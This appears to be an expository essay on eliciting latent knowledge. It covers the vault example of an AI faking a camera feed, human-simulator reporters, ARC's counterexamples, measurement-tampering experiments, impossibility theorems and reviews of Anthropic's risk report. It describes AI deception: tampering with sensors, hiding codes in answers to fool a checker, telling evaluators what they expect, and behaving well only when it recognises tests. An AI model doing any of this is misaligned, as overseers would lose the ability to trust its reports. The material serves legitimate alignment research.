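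The designer might learn enough from the patients she treats anyway. After the false report, she would treat patients without the marker and find that none of them benefited. If two-thirds of them needed treatment, the chance of five failures in a row would be 1 in 243. Fudenberg and Liang model a single decision, but note that a designer who observed outcomes over time could learn whether the AI is aligned.

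A different lie would leave no such record. Suppose the AI reports that 40% of patients need treatment whether or not they have the marker. This fits the average, so the designer treats nobody and never sees an outcome that contradicts the report. She forgoes the 0.4 points per patient that an honest report would have earned. To catch this lie, her sample has to include patients whom the report gives her no reason to treat.

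## A camera that shows the same picture either way

A designer can expose a false medical report by treating a few patients and recording the results, provided she can trust her records. If the AI can alter the records, collecting more may not help.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating a large array of sensors and other devices. For each sequence of actions the AI could take, a part of it called the predictor works out what the vault's camera would show. People can't follow the actions, so they judge each plan by its predicted video, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. That plan might stop a thief, or it might let him take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place.

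The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict the faked video, so in some sense the AI knows that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting the AI to report such facts *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

### Why the video can't support a reward

The camera is the overseer's only check on the AI's report.

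| Knowledge state | Camera shows the diamond | Camera shows an empty stand |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond gone, camera working | 0 | 1 |
| Diamond gone, camera faked | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary theft has a separation of 1, the highest possible, from a safe diamond. But a faked camera gives the same row as a safe diamond, so no reward based on the video can make the AI prefer to report truthfully in both states. If the AI gains a point whenever the overseer believes the diamond is safe, she can offer a flat point for admitting a theft. An AI that has lost the diamond then gains nothing by hiding the loss, but one that has kept it safe earns just as much by falsely reporting a theft.

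A fake picture that glitched visibly one time in 1,000 would hardly help, because the overseer would need a top reward of at least 1,000 to give honest reports an average advantage of one point.

The AI's search selects for identical rows, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that out of a million plans, 10,000 protect the diamond and 100 fake the camera perfectly. About 1% of the plans with good videos are fakes. Against a more skilful thief, perhaps only ten plans protect the diamond while the same 100 fake the camera, so about 91% of the plans with good videos are fakes.

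### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter* to the AI. The reporter uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The overseer trains it on cases she can judge with confidence, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only clumsily. She hopes it will also answer honestly in cases she can't judge.

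She wants a *direct translator*, a reporter that puts the predictor's inferences about the diamond into human terms. She might instead get a *human simulator*, which computes what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone.

| Situation | Overseer's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Safe | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Theft in full view | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
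| Clumsy tampering | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Perfect fake | Safe | "Gone" | "Safe" |

If the overseer marks the answers against her own conclusions and one training case in 100 is a perfect fake, the translator scores 99% and the simulator 100%. If she uses only cases that she judges correctly, both score 100%, so training on her marks doesn't favor either one.

Something else, such as a preference for simpler models, has to break the tie between a human simulator and a translator. The simulator needs a model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a way to find each human concept among the predictor's computations. That favours the translator if the predictor represents the world much as people do. If the predictor works with, say, the positions of individual atoms, finding "the diamond" among them could be more complicated than simulating a person.

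Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any possible case, however unlikely, in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that it would usually fail. Christiano gave a 50% chance that some method would work in every case.

### More sensors and better labels

Installing more cameras can help. If the AI has a 5% chance of overlooking each of ten hidden cameras, independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one will record the theft, and the minimum top reward for a one-point margin falls to 2.5. But if the AI can learn where all the cameras are, the separation is zero again.

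The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers sensors whose readings the overseer keeps out of the predictor's training but shows to people before they judge the reporter's answers. A human simulator can adapt by predicting these readings too, then working out what a person would conclude from all the sensors together. It may be able to guess where the held-back sensors are from the overseer's past actions.

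She could also train a model to predict what *any* sensor would show from its description, then ask about sensors she never built. But all the training examples come from sensors that exist. If the model can detect that a described sensor doesn't exist, it may treat the description as evidence of a problem with the data, and its prediction could be meaningless.

A second AI could also design an experiment to expose tampering, such as building an X-ray machine to show that the room is empty. But the experiment might itself fake the evidence of tampering. The overseer could trust only short experiments, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking it from scratch. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI that can spend 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering that takes *N* steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps then takes only 10 to expose, but tampering that took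 3,100 steps takes 300, so the most elaborate tampering would be the hardest to distinguish from no tampering.

Better labels have a similar problem. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, sometimes tampers with the camera on purpose, and labels those cases correctly. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits weakness 9, while an observer checks only weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer scores worse than the translator, but one that simulates a person who checks all 100 scores as well as the translator. That reporter will still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

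AI assistants could teach the overseer more, perhaps through debate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods work as intended. They still find that the assistants may not teach her enough, because training an AI to make predictions may take far fewer resources than training assistants to explain them. In their example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train. If the overseer doesn't have the resources to train such assistants, the vault's AI may be able to tamper in ways she can't learn about in time.

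### Rewarding consistency and usefulness

The overseer can also look for patterns across many answers. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator reports tampering only in the visible case, which might look suspicious. Christiano and colleagues think such checks could make a dishonest reporter's task much harder, possibly harder than translating. But they can't rule out a reporter that learns to tell consistent false stories.

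In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a competition for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples the center had already published. The center's *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and gives a further counterexample to each.

One proposal is for the overseer to penalise large changes in the answer when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. For example, a thief takes one second to put up a screen showing a film of the diamond. He repeats the theft, halving the time on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A translator would answer "gone" all ten times, while a human simulator would answer "gone" nine times and then "safe", although the last two attempts are nearly the same. But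 a small internal change can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores information as sentences, for example, adding "not" to one of them reverses its meaning.

Several winning proposals reward the reporter when its answers help another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A safe diamond and a perfect fake produce the same video, so a human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, while a translator's answers differ and so carry more information. But a dishonest reporter can also convey information by hiding a code in its choice of words. If the overseer prevents this by allowing only "yes" or "no", the reporter could put the code into its answers to questions she can't check, such as questions about the far side of the moon. She could leave out irrelevant questions like these, but she also can't check whether someone has tampered with the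 camera, and that question is relevant. As with peer scores, the reward would favour a shared code over the truth if the code carried more information.

These counterexamples vary in strength. The Alignment Research Center thinks that hiding a code in the wording is almost always possible, but that it takes a substantial further assumption to say one can be found that survives the restrictions. Another group of proposals compresses the predictor's state so that the reporter can answer questions but can't work out what a person would see. The center isn't sure that its own counterexample to these proposals is computationally feasible.

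The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using cases without tampering to find the usual explanation for why the diamond appears safe on video, then testing whether that explanation still holds in a new case. Like a lie detector, this method looks inside the AI, where tampering may look different from a safe diamond even if the video is the same.

We may not always be able to tell two explanations apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives tests for prime numbers as a possible example. Every prime passes Fermat's test, a quick check that uses a randomly chosen number. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes unless the chosen number shares a factor with it. The center accepts that such pathological examples may interest only theorists.

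### Experiments on tampering

To test simple versions of the problem, Fabien Roger and colleagues published four text datasets in 2023 on *measurement tampering*, in which an AI manipulates several measurements to make it look as if the result is good. Each example includes measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, a detector has to decide whether the outcome was real or the result of tampering. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the detector has to use something else, such as the activations of a model that predicts them. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

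In 2024, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used probes to look for the correct answers in the models' activations. Their best probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The correct answers could still be found in the activations, but neither group's models had learned to hide such information from the detector.

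### When perfect marks still allow a dishonest model

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns the vault argument into theorems. It defines an honest answer as one that states the value the agent considers most likely. An agent that is 51% sure some code is safe is therefore honest if it says "safe" without mentioning its doubts. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer it expects the evaluator to consider correct. The evaluator can be a person, a set of tests or any other source of feedback, so the human simulator is one kind of evaluation simulator.

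The paper proves that an agent's honest answers are always true if it has enough information to identify the right answer and is capable enough to use that information. In that case, rewarding correct answers also rewards honesty, as long as the evaluator knows which answers are correct.

Theorem 5.1 applies when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, meaning that the agent can tell that the evaluator will probably choose an answer that is probably wrong. In that case, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in training is an evaluation simulator. Suppose an engineer labels programs as safe or faulty and always overlooks one kind of bug, which appears in 2% of the training programs. An honest agent that gets every program right scores 98%, while an agent that predicts the engineer's labels scores 100%.

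Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 10% of programs at random, the correct answer is still the best prediction of her label, so honest agents and simulators give the same answers and both average 90%.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose the developers remove every program with the overlooked bug from the training set. The honest agent, which says what is true, and the simulator, which says what the evaluator will say, then behave the same way in training, and both score 100%. They give different answers only when someone asks about a program with that bug. According to the theorem, training may produce the simulator if it does not favour one agent over another that does equally well.

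The paper defines a training method as "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either one. If a method is indifferent between an honest agent and a dishonest one, it follows almost immediately that the developers can't be certain of getting the honest one. The more substantive claim is that even perfect feedback doesn't remove this uncertainty.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It is consistent with a method that produces honest agents 99% of the time and with one that almost never does. It also doesn't rule out methods that use information about what happens inside the model, or an argument that training naturally favours honest agents. A rule that rejects weak agents narrows the set that training can select from, but doesn't help when the honest agent and the simulator are equally capable.

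The formal setting is also simpler than the vault. The agent and its developers describe the world using the same variables, so the question of whether the AI has a concept of "diamond" doesn't arise. In Theorem 5.1, the agent's answers affect only its reward, whereas in the vault they help decide which plan the AI carries out.

### Rewarding a model and shaping one

A seller needs bidders to be honest only during the auction, when the side bets apply, but developers want a model to stay honest even when no reward depends on its answers.

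A check that works perfectly for an auctioneer can be useless to a developer who is uncertain about the model that training has produced. An answer key, for example, can reward honest answers to every question it covers without resolving that uncertainty.

| Model that training produced | Score on checked questions | Answer when the evaluator would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 100% | What the model believes |
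| Evaluation simulator | 100% | What the evaluator would believe |

The two models have identical results on the checked questions, so more questions of the same kind won't distinguish them. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen reports and find no lies, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such reports are lies. That applies only to reports that could have been sampled, so it would not cover perfect fakes if the auditors had no way to investigate them.

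Unpredictable audits give the model an incentive to answer honestly on unchecked questions too, but only if the audits continue after training and the model still responds to the reward. They don't help with questions the model can identify as impossible to check.

Whether honesty carries over to such questions depends on how models generalise. The experiments with confessions and lie detectors gave mixed evidence. Researchers could measure the results of those experiments because they knew the right answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter most to an overseer.

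### Reviewing a developer's evidence

Developers already have to make judgements of this kind about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the company's models might be misaligned in ways it hasn't discovered, and concludes that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. The report bases this on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, on how Anthropic trained the current models, and on tests of their alignment.

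Anthropic lists several reasons it might be wrong. Its models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get the same results on any test that both recognise. Anthropic also acknowledges misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

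Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

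Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.
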